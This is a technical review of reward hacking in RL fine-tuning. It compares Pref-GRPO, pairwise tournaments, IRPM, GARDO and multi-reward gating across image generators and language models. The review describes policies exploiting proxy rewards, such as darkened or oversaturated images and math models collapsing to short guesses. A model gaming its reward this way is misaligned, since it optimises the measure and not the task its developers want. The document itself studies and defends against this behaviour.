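Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, 3.25 on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench. The lead is largest on UniGenBench, which the researchers designed, and its prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts. The researchers checked Gemini's verdicts against human judgement, and the methods rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, so the ranking does not depend on UniGenBench alone, though the size of the lead may.

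The image-quality results are less informative about reward hacking, because the measures can rise while the images get worse. Wang and colleagues measured quality with UnifiedReward, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, and Pref-GRPO came first on all four. But the policy trained on HPSv2, whose pictures were visibly oversaturated, also scored higher than the untrained model on all four. Its PickScore, for example, was 22.62 against 22.42, and its aesthetic score was 6.20 against 6.13.

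The UnifiedReward scores are also puzzling. The policy trained on those scores received 3.14 and the Pref-GRPO policy 3.26, although an over-optimised policy should do especially well on the reward model it has learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues may have evaluated the score-trained policy before the worst of the over-optimisation, in which case the table and the darkened pictures describe different stages of training.

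### Most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge

Pref-GRPO uses win rates instead of scores as rewards, and it replaces UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. Wang and colleagues tested the first change alone by keeping UnifiedReward, comparing its scores for each pair of images and using the resulting win rates as rewards. The policy trained this way scored 64.32 on UniGenBench, only 0.70 points higher than the one trained on the scores themselves. The other 5.14 points of Pref-GRPO's lead, 88% of the total, appeared only when UnifiedReward-Think replaced UnifiedReward. On GenEval, the switch to win rates accounted for 0.85 of the 3.25 points.

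Conversion looks more useful in the sample images than in the UniGenBench scores. The dark style became much less pronounced when UnifiedReward's scores were turned into win rates, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that fitting preferences stabilises training. The two results are compatible, because UniGenBench measures whether the right things are in the picture, and a picture that is too dark can still contain all of them. Conversion may have accounted for much of the reduction in reward hacking, while the new judge improved how well the policy followed prompts.

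The evidence for that division is uneven, because the benchmark covers 600 prompts while the claim of less darkening rests on selected pictures. The cap on outliers is one possible mechanism. Another is that the converted reward moved the policy more slowly, so that it had drifted less by the end. Wang and colleagues make this objection to a rival remedy, shrinking the advantages, which they say amounts to lowering the learning rate. To rule it out for win rates, they would need to compare the two policies at equal distances from the starting model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in 2022 using the KL divergence.

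Three of the ten categories account for 60% of the overall gain from the new judge. Compared with the policy trained on UnifiedReward scores, Pref-GRPO improved by 12.69 points on rendering text, 12.04 on logical reasoning and 10.11 on compound prompts, which combine several features or ask for imaginary objects. Judging these categories requires careful checking, such as reading the letters on a sign, and a judge that reasons before answering should be better at that.

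The experiment does not isolate Wang and colleagues' claim that comparing images is more reliable than scoring them, because UnifiedReward-Think, unlike UnifiedReward, takes both images as input together and also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two further runs would help separate these effects, one with UnifiedReward-Think scoring each image alone and one with UnifiedReward comparing pairs directly. If most of the gain comes from the reasoning, a developer could get it without the pairwise comparisons, which slow each training step. *GARDO* (2025) also criticises these comparisons as computationally demanding and limited to preference models.

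### Flipping a tenth of the comparisons

Wang and colleagues also tested the method with 10% of the comparisons flipped. Win rates ought to tolerate this well, because each one averages several comparisons. Suppose the judge ranks eight images consistently and each of the 28 results then has a 10% chance of being reversed, so that about three are wrong. The best image's expected win rate falls from 1 to 0.9, and the worst image's rises from 0 to 0.1. Each image's win rate will typically be off by a further 0.11 in either direction. The flipped win rates still have a correlation of about 0.92 with the true ones, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the lost spread.

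Random flips, like the random label errors in the Cambridge experiment, are easier to withstand than a consistent bias. A judge biased towards dark images would err in the same direction in every group. If it picked the darker image in every close comparison, the darkest of eight similar images would have a win rate of 1, and the policy would learn to darken its pictures, much as it did under UnifiedReward's scores. A test of resistance to reward hacking would need to flip comparisons in favour of one visual feature and measure whether that feature becomes more common in the policy's images.

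### A second comparison, in driving videos

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) provides a small independent comparison. The system generates videos of rare driving situations, such as a car rolling over or spinning on the spot. Its developers trained one version with pairwise win rates and another with scores from a pointwise model, each for 200 steps on the same five scenarios, with all other settings unchanged. The pointwise scores led to limited improvement and sometimes to reward-hacking artefacts, while the win rates produced vehicles with better shapes, textures and lighting.

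Like Wang and colleagues, the developers attribute the result to normalisation amplifying negligible score differences. The arithmetic above applies to their videos too, so the explanation has the same weakness. The comparison also replaces the pointwise model with a pairwise one, so it again cannot separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the judge's quality. It covers five scenarios, and the results were judged by eye. It supports the claim that pairwise training can produce better images than pointwise training, but does not establish why.

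## What pairwise comparison costs and which rewards it suits

In *GARDO*, a December 2025 paper on reward hacking in image generators, Haoran He and colleagues object that Pref-GRPO takes a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of images, and that it works only with preference models. Pref-GRPO does make many comparisons, although several groups training language models have found ways to use far fewer. Its pairwise judge does require a preference model, but a developer can compute win rates from any numerical score.

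### Counting calls and seconds

A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons or 8 scores. Doubling the group size doubles the number of scores but roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so 16 images need 120 comparisons or 16 scores. A group of 24, the size used in GARDO's experiments, needs 276 comparisons or 24 scores.

Wang and colleagues timed groups of 16 as well as groups of eight, with four groups in each training step:

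| Images per group | Pointwise calls | Pointwise time | Pairwise calls | Pairwise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

With 16 images, pairwise comparison made 7.5 times as many calls as pointwise scoring and took 4.4 times as long. The server handled about 22 calls per second under this heavier load, compared with 16 for groups of eight. Wang and colleagues give no timing for groups of 24, but at 22 calls per second, the 1,104 comparisons for four such groups would take about 50 seconds.

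These timings don't account for the hardware used, and half of the eight GPUs only served rewards. The main Pref-GRPO experiment trained on 64 GPUs. If a run of that size handled more prompts per step, it would need a larger reward server to keep the wait as short.

The length of a whole training step is also missing, so the extra wait is hard to interpret. An additional 17 seconds would lengthen a two-minute step by 14% and a 20-second step by 85%.

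An earlier version of the Pref-GRPO paper, which first appeared in August 2025, gives the number of pairs compared but no timings. Wang and colleagues added timings, along with the test in which they flipped a tenth of the comparisons, in a version that was online by April 2026.

### Comparing fewer pairs

The pair count matters more for language models, because a judge may have to read two long reports, or two full records of an agent's actions, for each comparison. Judges also tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Developers can cancel this bias by judging each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls to 56 for a group of eight. Wang and colleagues' 112 calls for four groups come to 28 per group, so their judge saw each pair in only one order.

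The remedy that needs the fewest comparisons uses an anchor. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a method called BRPO, which picks one answer at random from a group of G and compares each of the others with it. That takes G−1 comparisons, one fewer than the number of scores a pointwise judge would give. The result is less detailed because the other answers are not compared with each other. In a group of eight, the anchor is the best or worst answer a quarter of the time, and the other seven then all get the same verdict.

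*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried five tournament formats for training agents that plan trips or write research reports. A plain knockout did badly because the result depended too much on the draw, which could pair two of the best answers in the first round and eliminate one of them early. The paper's preferred format first ranks the answers against an anchor answer, which the policy writes by always choosing its most likely next token. It then runs a knockout in which the top-ranked answer meets the bottom-ranked one, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on.

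The ranking takes G−1 comparisons, and the knockout takes another G−1 because every match eliminates one answer. Zhang and colleagues report that this estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair. They measured accuracy against their own full comparison, so the result shows how well the shortcut reproduces the judge's verdicts but not whether those verdicts are right.

In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), each answer enters the tournament as soon as the policy finishes writing it, and is compared with the current best, median and worst answers. This avoids the delay in full pairwise comparison when one slow answer holds up all of its matches. But win rates are no longer comparable, because answers face opponents of different strength. An early answer may win all three of its matches against a weak field, while a better one that arrives later loses to a strong leader and wins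 only two. The method therefore fits Bradley–Terry scores, which account for each opponent's strength.

A fourth approach draws a fixed number of opponents for each answer. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a pairwise judge called RRM that compares each answer with four others. For eight answers that makes 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to judge every pair once. Drawing four opponents per answer reduces the number of comparisons only when there are ten or more answers.

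The table gives the number of judgements for one group, with each pair judged in one order only. The figures for the *Reasoning Arena* format assume that the first few answers are compared with whichever answers are already there.

| Scheme | Formula | 8 outputs | 16 outputs | 24 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each output | G | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Compare every pair | G(G−1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 276 |
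| One anchor | G−1 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| Anchor, then seeded knockout | 2(G−1) | 14 | 30 | 46 |
| Current best, median and worst | 3G−6 | 18 | 42 | 66 |
| Four opponents each | 4G | 32 | 64 | 96 |

### Do fewer comparisons produce a worse policy?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained both ways in *Tournament-GRPO*. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used web search to write eight research reports per prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged them. Each win in a knockout earns a report one point, so the winner gets three points and the four reports that lose in the first round get none. One knockout cannot separate those four, so the researchers shuffled the draw, repeated the tournament and added up the points.

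The scores below come from Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, on which the untrained policy scored 32.13.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
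| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Yang and colleagues highlight the run with three knockouts, which took 67.77 hours, compared with 88.59 for comparing every pair, and scored 6.03 points higher after the first epoch. It took 24% less time and used 25% fewer judge calls, as one would expect if judging were the bottleneck. After the second epoch, however, it scored 2.76 points lower.

The scores show no clear trend as the number of knockouts grows. More knockouts should make the ranking more reliable, so the fall from 52.28 with three to 46.33 with four probably reflects chance differences between runs. Those differences are about as large as the reported lead. Two knockouts beat full comparison after both epochs and used half the calls, and a single knockout nearly matched it by the end. The experiment gives no sign that skipping comparisons lowers quality, but it is too noisy to show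 which format is best.

Yang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the judge reads four reports at once and picks two. One tournament then takes three calls instead of seven, but the judge still reads 12 reports, compared with 14 in the pairwise tournament and 56 when comparing every pair. A single tournament using this variant scored 48.79 and then 53.14, ahead of full comparison both times.

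Unlike the Pref-GRPO experiment, this one tested scoring and pairwise comparison with the same judge. When the judge gave each report a single overall score, the policy reached 38.60 after one epoch and then dropped to 32.14, back where it had started. When the reward was a win rate based on every pair, the policy kept improving. But GDPO, a pointwise method that treats each criterion in the judge's marking scheme as a separate reward, matched full pairwise comparison, reaching 50.71 after two epochs.

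All these results share a weakness because the 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the rewards also graded the final test. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's preferences would still have scored well.

### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

Song and colleagues avoid comparisons during policy training. Their judge reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, so a group of G answers needs G judgements. Such a judge is hard to train because human preference data records which answer people preferred, but not what score each answer deserved.

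IRPM avoids this by having the judge critique and score each answer in a pair several times. Suppose it gives the answer people chose scores of 7, 8, 6 and 5, and the rejected answer 6, 5, 7 and 4. The rejected answer's mean is 5.5, so the first three critiques of the chosen answer each earn +1 and the fourth earns −1. A critique of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the chosen answer's mean of 6.5. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards. If people marked the chosen answer as much better, its scores must exceed the rejected answer's mean by more than one point to earn +1.

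The researchers tried four other ways of setting the reward, two of which are relevant to win rates in general. When they rewarded each critique with the Bradley–Terry probability that the right answer would win, training collapsed, because the judge could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even when the order was already correct. They also tried rewarding each critique with its win rate, the share of opposing scores that its own score beat. A win rate cannot rise above 1, and training stayed stable, although comparing each score with the other answer's mean worked better.

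For the timings, Song and colleagues trained three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same data and hardware. RM-R1 is a pairwise judge that reasons before it chooses.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Total | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 21 h | 38 h | 59 h | 133 s |
| Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 h | 108 h | 168 h | 560 s |
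| IRPM | 82 h | 47 h | 129 h | 210 s |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but saved 61 hours of policy training, a net saving of 39 hours. The saving grows if a developer uses the same judge for several policies. The ordinary reward model took less than half as long in total as either reasoning judge, so reasoning accounts for much of the judges' time.

The reasoning improves accuracy. On two benchmarks that test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, the ordinary model averaged 71.6%, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise judge trained on the same data 77.7%. With 8-billion-parameter judges and the same number of training samples, the pairwise judge scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than IRPM.

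IRPM's weakness is that it produces ties. It gave both answers exactly the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Two tied answers in a GRPO group get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. Averaging two scores per answer cut the ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut them to 0.47%, but each extra score requires another call to IRPM.

Song and colleagues then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with RRM or an existing Bradley–Terry model. When the judge scored each answer four times, which takes about as much compute as the pairwise judges, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1.

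These questions have right answers, so the gain is a real improvement and not just a higher reward. But the researchers trained for only one pass through the data and did not test whether accuracy would eventually fall with more training. The results therefore support IRPM as a way to save compute, but they do not show whether scoring answers one at a time makes the judge easier to exploit, the risk that pairwise comparison is supposed to reduce.

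### Turning other rewards into win rates

GARDO's second objection is that Pref-GRPO works only with preference models. Pref-GRPO's judge does have to be a preference model, but win rates can be computed from any set of scores by ranking them. GARDO does this itself to spot suspect images. The conversion takes almost no compute because comparing two scores needs no call to a reward model, so a group of 24 images still needs only 24 scores.

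Wang and colleagues tested conversion only on scores from UnifiedReward, which is trained on preferences, so their test does not show how conversion affects a reward computed by a program.

Converting a pass-or-fail reward to win rates doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes. Suppose a detector checks eight images for the requested text and five pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so GRPO gives each passing image an advantage of +0.77 and each failing image −1.29. With win rates, each passing image beats the three that failed and ties with the other four, so it gets 3/7, and each failing image gets 0. The mean falls to 0.268 and the standard deviation to 0.207, and dividing by this smaller standard deviation gives the same advantages of +0.77 and −1.29.

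The same holds for any number of passes, because two values always normalise to the same pair of advantages, however far apart they are. A policy that learns to produce legible text on a blurred background will learn it just as fast with win rates as with the raw reward. This depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the gap between a pass and a fail would be 1 for the raw reward and 3/7 for the win rate, so converting to win rates would only make the update smaller.

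Conversion to win rates does change a rule-based reward that gives partial credit, sometimes for the worse. Suppose four images get 100%, 90%, 90% and 10% of the requested letters right. The raw scores give advantages of +0.76, +0.48, +0.48 and −1.72, so the policy moves towards the three nearly correct images and away from the bad one. Pref-GRPO's formula counts a tie as a win for neither side, so the win rates are 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. The advantages become +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, and the policy now moves away from the two images with only a tenth of the letters wrong. Counting a tie as half a win would raise their advantages only to zero, so the policy still wouldn't move towards them.

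A developer can also keep the rule as it is and add its score to a win rate. Yang and colleagues add a format check on each report, which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, to a tournament reward that runs from 0 to 1. A report that wins its tournament in the wrong format therefore gets the same total as one that comes last in the right format. The two rewards need sensible weights, because a model would lose little by breaking a rule worth much less than a tournament win.

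Pairwise judges can add most to a rule-based reward when the rule scores every answer the same, for example when all eight answers to a mathematics problem are right. *Reasoning Arena* runs its tournaments on such groups and has a judge compare the reasoning. This brings back a kind of reward that a policy can fool, as Rentschler and Roberts's policy did with its padded solutions.

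## An ensemble used only to spot suspect samples: GARDO

A program that checks spelling gives full marks to an image of a shop sign with the right letters, even if the background is blurred and noisy. Converting its scores to win rates doesn't change this. *GARDO* keeps such a program as the only reward and uses two other reward models to find images whose scores look too high. It applies a KL penalty only to those images, which are about a tenth of the total.

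The usual approach of penalising every image slows learning. In one GARDO experiment, the policy learned to draw a requested number of objects, from one to nine. The untrained model got 28% right. After 2,000 steps, the policy reached 77% without a KL penalty, 56% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 41% with 0.04. *GRPO-Guard*, which proposes a different remedy for over-optimisation in image generators, likewise found that a coefficient of 0.04 made text rendering much slower to learn.

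Under a KL penalty, if two images earn the same reward, the trained policy keeps the starting model's preference between them. The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's weaknesses along with its strengths. GARDO argues that a policy needs the penalty only where the proxy reward ranks a worse image above a better one.

### Choosing which images to penalise

True quality is unknown during training, so GARDO uses disagreement among reward models as a sign that a score is wrong. For each prompt:

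1. The policy generates 24 images, and the proxy reward scores them. For text rendering, the score is 1 minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0.
2. Two small existing models score the same images. Aesthetic predicts how attractive people would find an image, and ImageReward predicts how well people would like it as a response to the prompt.
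3. GARDO ranks the images under each of the three scores and turns the ranks into win rates.
4. It computes how far each image's win rate under the proxy exceeds its average win rate under the other two models, and penalises the images with the largest excess.

The excess, which the researchers call uncertainty, is

$$U_i = w_i^{proxy} - \frac{w_i^{Aes} + w_i^{IR}}{2}$$

where each w is the number of images that image i beats, divided by the number of images. Here are three invented images from a group of ten:

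| Image | Win rate on text | Win rate on Aesthetic | Win rate on ImageReward | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect text, blurred background | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Good text, attractive picture | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Misspelt text, attractive picture | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.70 |

If GARDO penalises one image in ten, it penalises the one with the blurred background. The models disagree almost as much about the misspelt image, but the proxy gives that image the lower rank, so the policy has no inflated reward to exploit. The variance penalty in the Cambridge experiment would have penalised both kinds of disagreement.

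Ranking also makes scores on different scales comparable. Text scores run from 0 to 1 and Aesthetic scores lie around 5, so averaging them or taking the minimum would make little sense, but win rates share one scale. The researchers call the extra computation negligible. A group of 24 images needs 48 scores from the two light models, far fewer calls than comparing every pair would need, and a whole training step took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs.

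GARDO starts by penalising 10% of images. It raises this share by a tenth when the average uncertainty in a batch exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. This rule cannot gauge reward hacking, because without ties every scoring model produces the same average win rate, so the average uncertainty is always zero. Only ties change this average. When many images have perfect text, none of them beats the others, so the average falls and GARDO penalises a smaller share. In the experiments the share stayed near 10%, so the adjustment probably mattered little.

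### A moving reference and a bonus for variety

GARDO also replaces the reference model that the penalty measures distance from with a copy of the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes 0.0001, and at the latest after 100 training steps. A run of 600 steps therefore uses at least six references. The penalty slows the policy's drift but no longer ties the policy to the original model, so small errors can accumulate from one reference to the next.

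*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such resets on language models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Adding resets to a KL penalty sometimes improved results. The paper's own method, which penalises large gradients during training, usually did better than the KL penalty with or without resets. But with the most accurate reward model, reward hacking was rarer and resets did slightly better than the paper's method. This would be expected if resets let a policy follow its reward more freely, whether or not that reward is accurate.

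The remaining part of GARDO rewards variety, since policies that exploit a reward tend to keep producing the same picture. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, turns each image into a vector, and GARDO measures the cosine distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group. If the image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by that distance. Suppose one image has an advantage of 1.2 and a nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.1, while another has an advantage of 0.8 and a nearest neighbour at 0.3. Their advantages become 0.12 and 0.24, so the more distinctive image has twice the influence. Negative advantages stay the same, so the policy gains nothing by making bad images that are unusual.

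The researchers describe multiplying positive advantages by the distance to the nearest neighbour as amplifying the reward for varied images, but it mostly shrinks that reward. If the reported diversity score of 21.84 is in hundredths, two images generated from the same prompt by the untrained model are about 0.22 apart on average. The multiplication would then cut most positive advantages to a fifth or less and leave the negative ones at full strength. The policy would learn more from its failures than from its successes, which may itself limit over-optimisation.

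### Dropping the standard deviation

The researchers also tried a much simpler change to GRPO, which leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

Suppose four images have text scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and four images for another prompt have scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the division by the standard deviation, the first group gets +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, and the second gets +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Close scores therefore produce a smaller update, and the second group has five times as much influence as the first.

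The researchers give the same reason for this change as Wang and colleagues gave for Pref-GRPO. Unlike win rates, dropping the division reduces the influence of near-ties, and it needs no extra computation. But if the small gaps between scores are real, the policy learns little from them. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes methods that treat closely bunched scores as a shortage of signal. One of them, Pro-GRPO, generates extra images and keeps the most varied ones, so that the scores spread out.

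### Results on text rendering and object composition

The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium), an open image generator. The researchers trained it separately on two rule-based rewards, text rendering for 600 steps and GenEval for 2,000. GenEval uses detectors to check the number, colour and position of objects. The researchers then measured general image quality on 200 other prompts with HPSv3, a reward model that was trained on human preferences and not used to train the generator.

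| Training method | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-Medium) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| GRPO without standard deviation, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
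| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Plain GRPO clearly over-optimised. Its text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and HPSv3 fell almost twice as far after GenEval training. Dropping the standard deviation recovered 13% of the lost HPSv3 score on text and 6% on GenEval. Near-ties therefore explain little of the drop, although they may matter more with a preference model, whose scores are closer together than those of a spelling check.

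GARDO did best on text, where its score was within 0.01 of plain GRPO's and its HPSv3 score stayed slightly above the untrained model's. On GenEval, its HPSv3 score was 9.27, well above plain GRPO's 6.73 but below the untrained model's 9.70 and the 10.17 of the policy with a KL penalty on every image. That policy learned much less of the task, with a GenEval score of 0.81 against GARDO's 0.95. A developer who cares mainly about general image quality would prefer the KL penalty on every image.

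A longer run on text suggests that GARDO only delays over-optimisation. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval, which was not a training target in this run, fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

The case for GARDO over a uniform penalty is stronger with DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm that the researchers tried on GenEval. After 400 steps, GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. A uniform penalty scored 0.72 and 11.51 after 400 steps, and 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200. However, GARDO's diversity score was 14.57, below the base model's 21.84.

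Some of the new ability also carried over to harder tasks. The policy trained on pictures of one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty and 1% for the untrained model.

The table cannot show how much the ensemble itself contributed, because the version without the variety bonus combines selective penalties with a moving reference, and the paper reports no run with only one of them. A run that penalised a random tenth of the images would show whether it matters which images GARDO picks. The variety bonus, which does not use the ensemble, accounted for 0.53 of GARDO's 1.64-point HPSv3 lead over plain GRPO on text and 0.66 of its 2.54-point lead on GenEval.

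The comparison with the uniform penalty is also complicated because that baseline doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, while GARDO's pseudocode does. Advantages are much smaller without the division, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy more. The researchers also count Aesthetic and ImageReward among the "unseen" measures of quality, although GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. HPSv3 is better evidence because GARDO doesn't use it for this. None of the comparisons includes Pref-GRPO, so GARDO's advantage over pairwise rewards rests on its lower computing needs, not on a measured difference in quality.

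### Why not add the rewards together?

A developer who already has three scores could train on a weighted sum of them. GARDO tests this with a weight of 0.8 on the text score and 0.1 each on Aesthetic and ImageReward, without a KL penalty. The text score rose much more slowly than with the GARDO method. The comparison covers only the speed of that rise, so it does not show whether the weighted sum protected image quality.

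With a weighted sum, the policy can earn reward by exploiting flaws in Aesthetic as well as in the text detector, whereas under GARDO a higher Aesthetic score can only help an image avoid a penalty. The drawback is that the auxiliary models cannot teach the policy to make better pictures, because the penalty only keeps the policy near a recent version of itself.

Rewards for different qualities also conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on CLIP's text-matching score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but the scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. They consider weighted sums of rewards only partly effective against reward hacking, and say they require a lot of tuning. They instead set a separate target for each prompt, made up of the best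 combinations of scores the model can reach on it. Even so, only 17.1% of the resulting images beat the baseline on all four rewards at once.

The kind of reward added matters more than the number of rewards. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on HPS, a human-preference model, and scored the realism of its pictures on a separate benchmark. Training on HPS alone gave 0.45. Adding an object detector raised this to 0.48, but the pictures were still oversaturated. Adding a reward built to detect distorted or duplicated objects raised it to 0.58. The researchers made that reward by refining the instructions to an existing vision-language model, using only about 200 example images.

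### How a sum drifts to its easiest part

Li, Woo and colleagues showed in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026) that a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward is sound. They trained Qwen language models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. The two goals are compatible, since short correct answers exist. The table gives the share of held-out problems that a policy solved at least once in four attempts.

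| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 20.2% | 21.3% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 58.1% |

With equal weights, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens, little more than a guess in the required format. Their total reward rose because it is easier to be consistently brief than consistently correct. Li and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with three possible actions, that GRPO with equal weights always converges to the easier reward, even when the policy starts out favouring the harder one.

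Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 barely helped because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and two are short. The short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. On an easier problem, with one long correct answer and two short wrong ones, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.62, the short wrong ones −0.13 and the rest −0.47. So reducing the weight limits the reward for brevity on problems the model can already solve, but has no effect on the ones it can't, which are common early in training.

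Dropping the standard deviation lets the weight affect what the policy learns again. In the simplified model, the policy then learns to pursue correctness if its chance of success is higher than the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight. With a correctness weight of 0.9 and a brevity weight of 0.1, the ratio is 0.11, so problems that the policy solves less than about 11% of the time still push it towards short guesses. In the experiments, training with equal weights and no standard deviation still led to short guesses. The smaller model solved 17.4% of problems and the larger solved 21.2%.

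A weight that is safe for one model can fail for another. Li and colleagues replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately faulty one that favoured negative answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model still solved 61.6% of problems, while the smaller solved 4.0% and gave a negative answer almost every time. Smaller weights only delayed the smaller model's collapse. Li and colleagues' adaptation of Ba and colleagues' method also collapsed, although the original was designed for image generators and works differently.

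Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one reward primary. A short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer 0.5, and any wrong answer 0. This reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and shortened the answers by 33% and 44%. To choose the primary reward, they first train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. Training on brevity moved the smaller model 12 times as far per token as training on correctness did. This method needs an extra short run per reward, and they acknowledge that a reward causing little drift may still be a poor guide to what people want.

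GARDO has the same asymmetry, since one reward drives the learning and the others can only limit it. The rewards in its weighted-sum test were less lopsided than correctness and brevity, which may be why that policy learned slowly but did not collapse. But GARDO has no equivalent of the rule that a wrong answer earns nothing, so an image with perfect text and a ruined background still earns its full reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference.

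### What the dependence on auxiliary models means for video

The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is that GARDO needs auxiliary reward models, and they leave open whether it can scale to video generators. The auxiliary models can be unreliable. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible artefacts, such as duplicated limbs, and the other did not. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in about two-thirds of the pairs, but Aesthetic did so in only 42%, worse than chance. If a distorted hand does not affect the text detector's score and slightly raises Aesthetic's, GARDO can detect the flaw only through ImageReward. Flaws that all three models miss go unpenalised, as with any ensemble.

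Both auxiliary models were built to score still images. A developer could apply them to individual video frames, but they would miss a car that changes shape between two good-looking frames. A model that judges motion has to process many frames together, and the added computation would no longer be negligible if two such models ran on each of 24 videos per prompt. Generating videos also takes far more computation than generating images, which makes large groups less practical. Small groups give coarse win rates, with only four possible values for a group of four videos.

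Defences that rely on the training algorithm alone avoid this dependence. *GRPO-Guard* traces much of the over-optimisation in image generators to a fault in clipping, the limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. In Flow-GRPO, the limit never took effect on updates that made an image more likely, so the policy could shift too far towards high-scoring images. *GRPO-Guard* re-centres the limit so that it works in both directions. Human judges compared 100 pairs of images on each of two tasks, text rendering and GenEval, and clearly preferred its images to those from the uncorrected method. The correction uses no second reward model, so it could be applied to video without finding one.

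## Preference models without a single score in language-model training

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, so if it predicts that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it must also predict that A usually beats C. People's choices need not follow this rule. If one person ranks three answers A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A and a third ranks them C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

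A general preference model predicts which of two answers will win without assuming that each has a score, so it can represent preferences that form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge that reads both answers together, like the one in Pref-GRPO, can do the same, but it needs a separate run for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that needs only one run per answer.

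### Three answers in a circle

The network reads each answer separately and turns it into a few numbers, and a fixed formula then compares the numbers of any two answers. In the smallest version each answer gets two numbers, a and b, and the margin of answer i over answer j is

$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

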